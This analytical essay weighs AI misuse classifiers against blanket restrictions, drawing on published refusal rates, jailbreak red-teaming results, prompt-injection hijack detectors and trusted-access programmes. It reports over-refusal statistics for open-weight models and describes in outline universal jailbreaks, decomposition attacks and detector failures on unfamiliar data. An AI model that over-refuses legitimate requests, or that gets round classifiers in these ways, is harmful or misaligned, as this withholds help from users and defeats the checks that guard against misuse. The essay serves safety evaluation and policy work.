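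### Predicting suicide

Researchers have worked on predicting suicide for about 50 years, with modest success. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated how accurate a prediction must be for a prevention programme based on it to cost at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained, their threshold for a worthwhile programme. They simulated American adults who have a primary care doctor and who make about 175 suicide attempts per 100,000 people each year. A model flags some patients, and the clinic offers them one of two kinds of help. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs $96 per patient and reduces attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs $1,088 per patient and reduces them by 53%.

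With a specificity of 95%, which is an F of 5%, the model needs an H of at least 17.0% to justify the phone calls (95% confidence interval 7.4% to 37.3%) and 35.7% to justify the therapy (23.1% to 60.3%). Three existing models had an H of 26%, 33% and 48% at the same specificity, so all three meet the threshold for the calls and one meets it for the therapy. Even so, with an H of 25%, the calls would reduce suicide deaths by only about 3% and the therapy by about 10%.

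A classifier breaks even against doing nothing when r equals H/F, so these requirements imply an r of about 3.4 for the calls and 7 for the therapy. Both are above 1, so offering either to every patient would cost more than it is worth. Ross and colleagues compare targeting only with usual care, which is the right comparison for this population. They also found that halving the population's risk doubled the H a model needs, which fits the formula because halving a small π doubles r.

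Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic about these models. Their review, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that tracked a whole group of patients, the models caught about 45% of those who went on to harm or kill themselves and wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of the others. The two ends of the window are the likelihood ratios reported in the review, with H/F between 6.5 and 9.9 and (1−H)/(1−F) about 0.6. They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They want hospitals to assess the needs of every patient who comes in after self-harm, and to offer all of them effective aftercare.

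The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the best policy differs between their patients. About 16% of people whom a hospital has treated for self-harm will harm themselves again within a year. For those a typical model classifies as low risk, the estimated risk is still about 10%. Ross and colleagues' results put the break-even risk at about 0.8% for the phone calls and 1.7% for the therapy. If those figures hold for hospital patients, even patients classified as low risk should get help, so a blanket policy is best. In primary care, where the average risk is a small fraction of 1%, a blanket policy would be wasteful.

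Spittal and colleagues also object that most of the people a model flags won't go on to harm themselves. This argument is weaker, because the 6% to 17% precision they found can be ample when the help is cheap and the outcome terrible. Their objection that the models miss more than half of cases is more serious, but it supports helping everybody only if it is also worthwhile to help the patients the model doesn't flag.

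Neither paper has very solid evidence. Ross and colleagues estimated treatment effects mostly from people who had sought help at emergency departments, often after an attempt, and they recommend pilot studies before any large rollout. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of their 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. For self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.93 in studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, but 0.80 in studies that tracked whole groups. A developer who tests a misuse classifier on hand-picked harmful and harmless requests could get a similarly inflated result.

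### Measures for a whole population

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) made the classic case for covering everybody. He contrasted a high-risk approach, which tries to protect susceptible individuals, with a population approach, which tries to control the causes of disease in everyone. Using blood pressure and cholesterol as examples, he argued that a small reduction across a whole population can prevent more deaths than treating only the people with high levels, because many people at slightly raised risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. The chemistry filter similarly misses most harmful questions at its high cutoff. It flags about 10% of all questions but clears 78 of the 100 harmful ones.

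Rose also observed that if everyone in a population is exposed to a cause, comparing the sick with the healthy won't reveal that cause, only who is more susceptible. Access to a capable AI model could be such a cause. Records of past misuse may show which users are more likely to misuse it, but not how much harm would disappear if nobody had the capability.

The population approach works best when the measure is mild. Eating slightly less salt is a very small burden on each person, so B is tiny and r is small even if few people benefit. Blocking every chemistry question is a much heavier burden, and Rose's argument supports it only if it prevents a correspondingly large harm.

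Governments face a related choice in social policy when they use predictions to decide who gets help. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2024) asks whether a planner with limited resources should improve the predictions or help more people. Each person would gain some amount w from help, and the planner helps those with the highest predicted gains, up to a share α of the population. The prediction-access ratio is the welfare gained from a small increase in access divided by the welfare gained from a small improvement in prediction. If w is normally distributed and the predictor explains a share γ² of its variance, the ratio is about γ/α.

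Suppose a school district can tutor 1% of its pupils, and its predictor explains 1% of the variance in how much they would gain, so γ is 0.1 and the ratio is 10. Expanding the tutoring is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as improving the predictor by an equal step. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether somebody finds a job, the ratio is almost always higher, and with the same figures it is about 100.

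Perdomo's finding that a planner with a weak predictor should cover more people instead of refining the predictor applies only to interventions that are good for most recipients, and only when access is below the share who would benefit. Under those conditions, helping one more person is nearly always an improvement. The finding therefore gives little support to blanket restrictions. A restriction benefits society only when it falls on a harmful user, and society loses B each time it falls on anyone else. In traffic with one harmful case in 1,000, the theorem's condition would cover only restrictions on fewer than one user in 1,000. Perdomo warns that the theory for harmful interventions probably looks quite different, partly because prediction must then also rule out people whom the intervention would hurt.

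Restrictions also aren't scarce. A tutor can teach only so many pupils, but a developer can block a million users as easily as a thousand. Perdomo's formulas still wouldn't fit well if we treated access to the model as the good that the planner hands out, because a normal distribution poorly describes a population in which 999 people each gain 1 and one person does 5,000 of damage. Comparing the two marginal gains, as Perdomo does, is still useful for restrictions, even though the formulas aren't.

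Another problem with targeting by risk is that the people at highest risk aren't always the ones an intervention affects most. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, checked this in five randomised trials of cash grants for poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk of a bad outcome gained more on average, but the gains varied a lot in ways that risk didn't explain. Choosing people by expected gain worked substantially better when the researchers could estimate it accurately, but most of the trials hadn't collected enough data for that.

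For a misuse filter, the equivalent of the gain is the harm that a block averts, which can differ greatly between harmful users. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful chemistry questions account for 90% of the harm that blocking could avert, because they come from careful and determined people. If the filter catches three of those 10 and 57 of the other 90, its H is 60%, but its hit rate weighted by harm is about 33%, lower than the 40% rate at which it flags harmless questions.

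## How well current AI risk classifiers separate harmful from benign use

In published tests, the classifiers that AI companies use do much better than the invented chemistry filter. But developers rarely give a hit rate and a false-positive rate for the same traffic. They more often publish how frequently a classifier stops ordinary users, which is close to F, but the choice between a classifier and a blanket restriction depends mainly on H. This is because the blanket restriction is better when r is below (1−H)/(1−F), which is almost 1−H if F is only a few percent. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful cases, cutting F from 4% to 0.4% raises the upper end of its window from about 24 to 238 but leaves the lower end at about 0.05. A low refusal rate is therefore almost no evidence that a classifier is better than a blanket restriction.

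### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a list of allowed and disallowed content (for example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas), has Claude generate many example conversations from the list, and trains the classifiers on them. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

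Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both kinds of error. Of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using these figures as H and F gives a window from about 0.05 to 250. A firm that trusted them would choose a blanket restriction only if it averted more than about 20 times as much harm as the benign value it destroyed.

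Human attackers did better than the results on synthetic prompts suggest. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions. In an earlier trial of a prototype, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

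*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, in which a probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activations on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that sees both the question and the answer. In a month-long shadow deployment starting December 1, 2025, the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores, and flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers, people a developer asks to attack its system, made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would.

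Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The new design explains little of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The larger gains were in computing overhead, which is 3.5% of the old system's, and probably in robustness. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design. At that rate, they would have found about four in the 198,000 attempts on the new design, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

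The 0.05% is approximately an upper bound on F, because it includes any harmful queries the system caught. The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts isn't a miss rate, because an attempt can also fail when the model refuses or the attack is poor, and an attack that gets answers to three of the eight questions isn't counted as a vulnerability.

The closest thing to a hit rate comes from a separate test in which Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe alone on about 7,000 red-team exchanges from people whose attempts were not used in training. With the cutoff set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. An H of 98.6% and an F of 0.1% would give a window from 0.014 to nearly 1,000. Some of these attacks would presumably have failed without any classifier, so the true H is probably lower. The probe also flagged benign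 scientific requests, the kind a blanket restriction on chemistry would block, more often than the external classifiers did.

### The cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5

Millions of people have a good reason to ask about software flaws, while few have one for asking how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
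|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotaging power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data, hiding from antivirus software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system, normally with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
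| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic says that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as hiding from detection software or moving data out covertly, but it blocks these requests because they help attackers far more. The high-risk dual use category covers the daily work of many security professionals. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases in this category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifiers can't see this context, so the company imposes a blanket restriction within the category.

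This makes F ambiguous. When the classifier blocks a penetration tester with a signed contract, it has sorted the request correctly by Anthropic's categories, but the block is a false positive in the decision model because the tester is benign. A classifier could sort the four categories perfectly and still have a high F.

Fable 5's enlarged safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign use, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks are narrow, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only the margin, where the answers are unlikely to do harm. L is therefore small for these misses, and a plain hit rate would understate the classifier's performance.

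Anthropic has published only partial figures on how well this works. At launch in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every classifier on the model, including the biology and chemistry ones, which at first caught most requests in those fields (Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier). It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries for the constitutional classifiers. The figure is a useful upper limit on F across all users, but it is a poor guide to the rate for users who work on security. If one session in ten touched a restricted topic, and all the fallbacks came from those sessions, up to half of those sessions would have been affected.

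The evidence on H is also incomplete. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-turn requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is encouraging, but zero failures in 100 tries would be compatible with a miss rate of about 3%. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

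Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This discovery led to the June export-control order. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

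The 99% is a hit rate for one known technique, so it is weak evidence about H for cyber misuse in general. According to Anthropic, L was also close to zero in these cases. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocking the technique prevented almost no harm and left some programmers without answers. In the decision model that is a loss, unless attackers could have extended the technique to something more dangerous.

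Classifiers on later models seem to produce fewer false positives. Cyber requests fall back to a weaker model less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that, as of September 2026, false-positive rates on Opus 5 and 5.5 were lowest for biology, distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train another) and the development of frontier language models. This implies that they were higher for cybersecurity, the remaining category. Anthropic charges customers for requests in those three categories that it blocks before any output, but not for such requests in cybersecurity.

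### What refusal rates leave out

Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. A stricter filter has a higher F, but it has a higher H only if it separates harmful from benign use at least as well as the less strict filter.

OpenAI also said it withheld some details about the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.4 Thinking because they might help attackers, and a published list of misses would help them too. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding needless refusals. If so, the ROC curve has moved, since a lower cutoff alone would have improved one and worsened the other. OpenAI did publish a hit rate for the monitor on ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, which stopped 84% of the bad cases in one test set. Whatever the monitor's F, the lower end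 of its window is at least 0.16, so a blanket restriction would beat it if misuse did more than about six times as much harm as benign use did good.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors for 21 open-weight models. They had no separate classifier to test, because these models decide for themselves what to refuse. One error was over-refusal, the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, which is F. The other was harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that draw an unsafe answer, which is roughly 1−H. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two was −0.032, which is practically zero. Results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, show how this can happen:

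| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied window for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.002 to 125 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.003 to 9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 0 to 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.30 to 270 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.20 to 2.2 |

Qwen and DeepSeek both refuse almost no benign prompts, but DeepSeek gives an unsafe answer to nearly a third of the toxic ones. Airavata refuses the most by far and still does worse on toxic prompts than three of the others. If the models differed only in where they set the cutoff, those with more over-refusal would show less harmful compliance, whereas if they differed only in how well they tell harmful prompts from benign ones, the two errors would rise and fall together. They apparently differ in both ways, and the effects on the correlation roughly cancel. With only 21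 models, however, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible (95% interval about −0.46 to 0.41).

The windows in the table overstate how well the models separate harmful from benign prompts, because a weak model that answers a toxic prompt harmlessly counts as a success even though it flagged nothing. Al Hasan and Biswas also had two other language models judge the answers. The judges largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, so measurements of H depend more on the choice of judge. The tested models are mostly small, and the prompts are largely about hate speech and other offensive content, so the absolute figures probably don't carry over to guarded frontier models. The warning against inferring H from a refusal rate still applies to them.

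### Classifiers with both rates published

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, payment services and web browsers. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read. A detector can check the record of the agent's tool calls for signs of this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several such detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. One detector, a simple statistical model, uses which tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. Its AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.879, which most people would call good.

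Abbasi and colleagues set the detector's cutoff to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of sessions without attacks. Its window therefore runs from about 0.28 (0.229/0.808) to about 4.0 (0.771/0.192). If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, as Abbasi and colleagues assume, the detector would flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions in every 1,000 and 188 of the 980 others, so only 7.6% of flagged sessions would be hijacked.

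Even that precision may be good enough. At a 2% attack rate, halting every session the detector flags is better than doing nothing if stopping one hijack is worth more than about 12 benign sessions, and better than shutting the agent down if stopping one is worth less than about 173. The value of stopping a hijack might well fall within this range for an agent that books meeting rooms, but would probably be above it for one that can empty a company's bank account.

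Precision also depends on which benign sessions are in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The window would run from 0.26 to 6.5 in the first case but only from 0.37 to 2.0 in the second.

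Another detector also uses the order of the tool calls. It had a higher AUROC, 0.936, and flagged only 4.5% of benign sessions, but at its cutoff it caught 68.2% of attacks. Its window runs from 0.33 to 15, so it is better for a firm with a high r but worse for one deciding whether to shut the agent down. A lower cutoff might change this, but a firm comparing the two detectors by AUROC wouldn't notice the problem.

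Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that online platforms use to screen messages for fraud and abuse, did better in a similar test. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested it on 2,332 synthetic messages about six kinds of harm, including romance scams, bullying and the recruitment of money mules (people who move stolen funds). The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. On the English messages, the service flagged 88.6% of harmful cases (H) and 1.3% of harmless ones (F), which gives a window from about 0.12 to 68. Across categories, H ranged from 84.9% to 94.1% and F from 0% to 4.3%.

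For gambling harm, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. It still failed to flag 14.4% of the harmful ones, apparently because its cutoff for recommending action was too high. A firm with an r below 0.144 would do better with a blanket restriction than with the service at its current cutoff, but lowering the cutoff would be much better still.

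The table shows how precision changes as harm becomes rarer, if H and F stay the same. The last row is for the hijack detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift and tested on a different benchmark, AgentDojo.

| Classifier | H | F | Window for r | Precision at π = 10% | at 2% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers of 2025 | 94.9% | 0.38% | 0.05 to 250 | 97% | 84% | 20% |
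| Tuteliq Detect, English | 88.6% | 1.3% | 0.12 to 68 | 88% | 58% | 6% |
| Hijack detector | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.28 to 4.0 | 31% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Hijack detector, other benchmark | 22.5% | 22.4% | closed | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

On AgentDojo, the detector flagged hijacked and benign sessions equally often, so a firm might as well have picked sessions at random.

### Why test scores overstate performance in use

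Test sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic does. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. Network security has had the same problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) considers an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a real figure from 2011, and a tool that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of data packets. The tool would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

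The share of harmful cases in a test affects precision but not H or F, so a firm that knows its own harm rate can correct for it. Other problems do affect H and F, and these are harder to correct for.

The benign cases in a test may be too easy. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 are about hacking, and 20 of those 2,000 are malicious. A filter that recognises only the topic will flag all 2,000. On all the traffic, it has an H of 100%, an F of about 2% and an AUC of 0.99. On the hacking requests alone, its AUC is 0.5, because it flags every request. A firm deciding whether to switch off hacking questions needs the second measurement, because people who ask about cooking are unaffected either way. The 0.38% and 0.05% that Anthropic measured on general traffic should be read with caution for the same reason. If 1% of that traffic were about chemistry or biology and all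 the flags fell there, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would be 5% among those users.

Tuzhykov's results show how much the choice of harmless test messages matters, even for a fairly good classifier. The service flagged none of 358 harmless messages that were educational, unrelated to any harm or about an incident already over. It flagged 10 of 171 (5.8%) that closely copied a harmful message but left out the harmful part. A test that used only the easier messages would have measured F as zero.

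Classifiers also do better on data that resembles their training data. In the study of hijacked agents, a detector that looked only at the words in each session reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. It had learned patterns that came from how its training data was generated, such as the text "2026", which occurred in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. New tools cause a milder form of the same problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from the simple statistical model, its F rose from 19% to 66%.

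An unfamiliar source of harmful text can lower H in the same way. Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful messages that Claude wrote for the test, but only 19 of 28 (67.9%) from the Chinese model Qwen, which Tuzhykov held back as a check. Real fraudsters also write differently from Claude, but 28 messages are too few to show how much that would lower H.

The hardest thing to measure is what a classifier misses in real use, since a developer can't tell from its traffic who meant harm. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests, at most 2% of the flags are correct when one request in 100,000 is harmful, but all of them could be correct when one in 2,000 is. Developers rely on red-teamers because they know that every red-team attempt is an attack, but red-teamers are usually more skilled and persistent than most people with bad intentions. In Anthropic's public demo, an automatic grader also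 told them immediately whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn this. Red-teaming may therefore understate H for ordinary misusers, even if ordinary test sets overstate it. H may also fall after release as attackers change their methods in response to the classifier.

### Why topic is easier to detect than intent

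The topic of a request is usually clear from its wording. Cunningham and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses this in its biology safeguards. A fast classifier first decides only whether content is related to biology, and a second check that takes more compute then examines the content that is.

Some harm is also visible in the text. A recipe for mustard gas is dangerous no matter who asks for it, which is probably the main reason constitutional classifiers work as well as they do. Tuzhykov paired harmful messages with near-copies that left out the demand for money, passwords or secrecy. Tuteliq Detect classified both messages correctly in 93% of the pairs, so it was responding to more than the topic. It had more trouble when it had to work out who was speaking. It caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, although Tuzhykov didn't use the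 service's settings for such reports.

The text of a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. A penetration tester and a burglar can ask for an exploit in exactly the same words. A classifier that reads only the text will flag harmful and benign requests of this kind at the same rate (H = F), so the best policy is to block all of them or none.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a form of training that focuses on whether the model's output is safe instead of on whether the user means harm. The company considers a simple choice between answering and refusing especially unsuitable for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. The model can judge how detailed its own answer is much more easily than it can judge a user's intent. However, defenders and attackers get the same general answer, so safe-completions work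 as a blanket restriction on dangerous detail.

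## Topic, request or person: choosing what to classify

A developer that can't read intent from a request can look for another signal that separates harmful from benign use, and restrict only the area it identifies. The chemistry chatbot received 10,000 questions, 100 of them harmful. At an L of 500, blocking all of chemistry gave a loss of 9,900, and the 60% filter could barely improve on that. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are about poisons and explosives, and 90 of the 100 harmful ones are among them. If the firm blocks those 1,000 and answers the rest, it refuses 910 benign questions and answers 10 harmful ones, for a total loss of 5,910.

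The firm has only split its traffic into two areas with different cost ratios, and it still knows nothing about anyone's motive. For poisons and explosives, r is 910/45,000, or about 0.02, so the firm should block everything. For the rest of chemistry, r is 8,990/5,000, or about 1.8, so it should answer everything. This works only if harm is concentrated enough. At an L of 5,000, r for the rest of chemistry would be 0.18, and the firm would again block the whole subject.

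Subject matter is one of four signals that developers use.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The field a question belongs to | Answers for everyone with an ordinary reason to ask about that field | Harmful questions outside the field |
| Content of the request | Harm that is visible in the text, such as a working recipe | False alarms, and computing on every exchange | The purpose behind an ordinary-looking question |
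| Identity or credentials | Who is asking, and what post or licence they hold | Documents, waiting and privacy | Professionals with bad purposes, and stolen accounts |
| Behaviour over time | Patterns across many requests | Stored conversations, investigators, and harm done before the pattern shows | Work spread over several accounts or companies |

### How wide to draw a topic

A developer can greatly reduce the number of requests a topic restriction catches by redefining the topic, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Anthropic says it launched with a very broad classifier because building a better one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. The new version, released on August 7, cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.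 Fable 5 now helps people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

If the new classifier flags mostly a subset of what the old one did, Anthropic now considers about 85% of the requests it was rerouting in June safe enough to answer. That suggests the original boundary rerouted many safe requests, although Anthropic expected this and thought the risk of catastrophic misuse justified it.

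Patients and students gained most from the change. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Drawing the boundary more carefully won't help a virologist much, because the people the classifier should stop also ask about virology. The developer therefore needs information about who is asking.

### Checking the person

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Users can also make up the context they give in a chat. Wybitul therefore proposes that developers rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a post at an institution or a government certificate.

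Under this proposal, experts divide a field into categories by risk. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. When the model's answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, it refuses and tells the user which credential is needed. When the system is unsure of the category, it could answer but keep a more detailed log.

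Refusing by default is meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks an obviously harmful question into several ordinary ones. A classifier that evaluates each part separately lets them all through because each looks harmless. Under default refusal, someone without credentials would get answers to none of them.

Wybitul also suggests a way to make the category check hard to evade. A developer could train the model so that knowledge of each restricted category sits in its own small module, and a mechanism outside the model could check the user's authorisation whenever that module activates. An attacker who kept the module inactive would escape the check but would also lose access to the knowledge. Wybitul concedes this is still entirely theoretical.

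Wybitul calls access controls a strict improvement for requests that a developer already refuses, because a legitimate user can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. This is right about usefulness, but whether it holds for safety depends on who passes the check. Suppose the chemistry firm keeps its block on poisons and explosives but admits verified users, and 546 of the 910 benign askers pass. Their access adds 546, and each harmful asker who also passes subtracts 500, so the firm comes out slightly ahead if it admits one of the 90 harmful askers and behind if it admits two.

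Vetting flags everyone it doesn't clear, so 1−H is the share of harmful users it admits and 1−F is the share of benign users it admits. Trusted access beats a blanket restriction only when (1−H)/(1−F), the lower end of the window, is below r, which is 0.02 in this area. Low take-up among benign users raises this ratio, but lax checks on harmful users raise it far more. Verification might also lower L, since people who have shown a passport may hesitate to misuse what they learn, and investigators can trace them if they do.

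Requiring verification for answers that are currently open is harder to defend, because it takes away access that everyone has. Wybitul estimates that in the worst case for pathogen biology, where the classifier is so crude that every pathogen-related question requires verification, only 0.85% of queries would be affected. But as with refusal rates on general traffic, an average over all users doesn't show who is affected. Nearly all the burden would fall on people who work on pathogens or study them, and a biosafety certificate is a heavy requirement for an undergraduate with a question about antibodies.

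According to Wybitul, commercial identity verification costs under $2 per user, paid once. If a benign answer is worth ten cents, a $2 check recovers its cost after 20 answers. A professional would reach that number quickly, but someone asking out of passing curiosity never would.

### Giving defenders more than attackers

Differential access is a strategy for cybersecurity that goes beyond keeping attackers out, and tries to put powerful tools in the hands of the people who defend networks before attackers get them. It has three variants, which become stricter as the model's capabilities become more dangerous:

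- Promote access. The developer releases low-risk capabilities widely and may subsidise defenders who would otherwise not adopt them.
- Manage access. The developer opens medium-risk capabilities to selected defenders, with checks on customers and controls over which functions each can use.
- Deny by default. The developer gives the highest-risk capabilities to a handful of vetted defenders and monitors them continuously.

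How much access a defender gets also depends on how securely it could handle the tool and how many others rely on that defender. A supplier of widely used software would rank high on both, and a small shop would rank low.

In the decision model, this means letting B differ between users. Refusing a hobbyist an exploit does little harm, while refusing a team that protects a power grid could do a great deal, so a developer should accept a higher probability of misuse from the team. But many organisations that an attack could badly harm, such as hospitals, lack the staff and security to pass a strict check. Under the strictest variant, the developer or a government could run the model itself and hand over only the results, for example by staging a test attack on a hospital's network and reporting the weaknesses it found.

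### What the programmes require

Anthropic's three-tier Cyber Verification Program, reorganised in October 2026, lets approved firms do something similar for their clients. A firm's staff may use Claude on a client's systems if the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm needs a separate approval for each such service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

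| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Approved users | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
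| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest to security controls, which for the higher tiers include background checks on staff. A penetration testing firm can show it is legitimate with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government.

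Everyone in the programme still faces a blanket restriction on some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

OpenAI's process for biology depends more on the institution. For special access to life-science capabilities, OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Applicants go through their account representative, which presumably suits a drug company better than a small laboratory. Approved customers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponisation. On the form for its biology research programme, OpenAI asks the customer to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, such as whistleblower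 mechanisms, and basic controls against insider risk. An attestation is weaker evidence than a document that OpenAI could check, although a false attestation would breach the customer's agreement.

Biologists waited longer than security professionals for exemptions from Anthropic's restrictions. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5 came out, researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only the weaker Opus models. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government, and it has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. For anyone still waiting, a trusted-access programme is no better than a blanket restriction, so a long queue adds to F just as wrongly rejected applications do.

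### Wrongly shut out and wrongly let in

Some legitimate users can't qualify for access however long they wait. A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, which covers most penetration testing work. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, which depends partly on laws that an honest applicant can't change. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Wybitul notes that some certificates aren't available everywhere, and suggests that developers manually approve researchers in places without them until they can agree on a solution with regional authorities.

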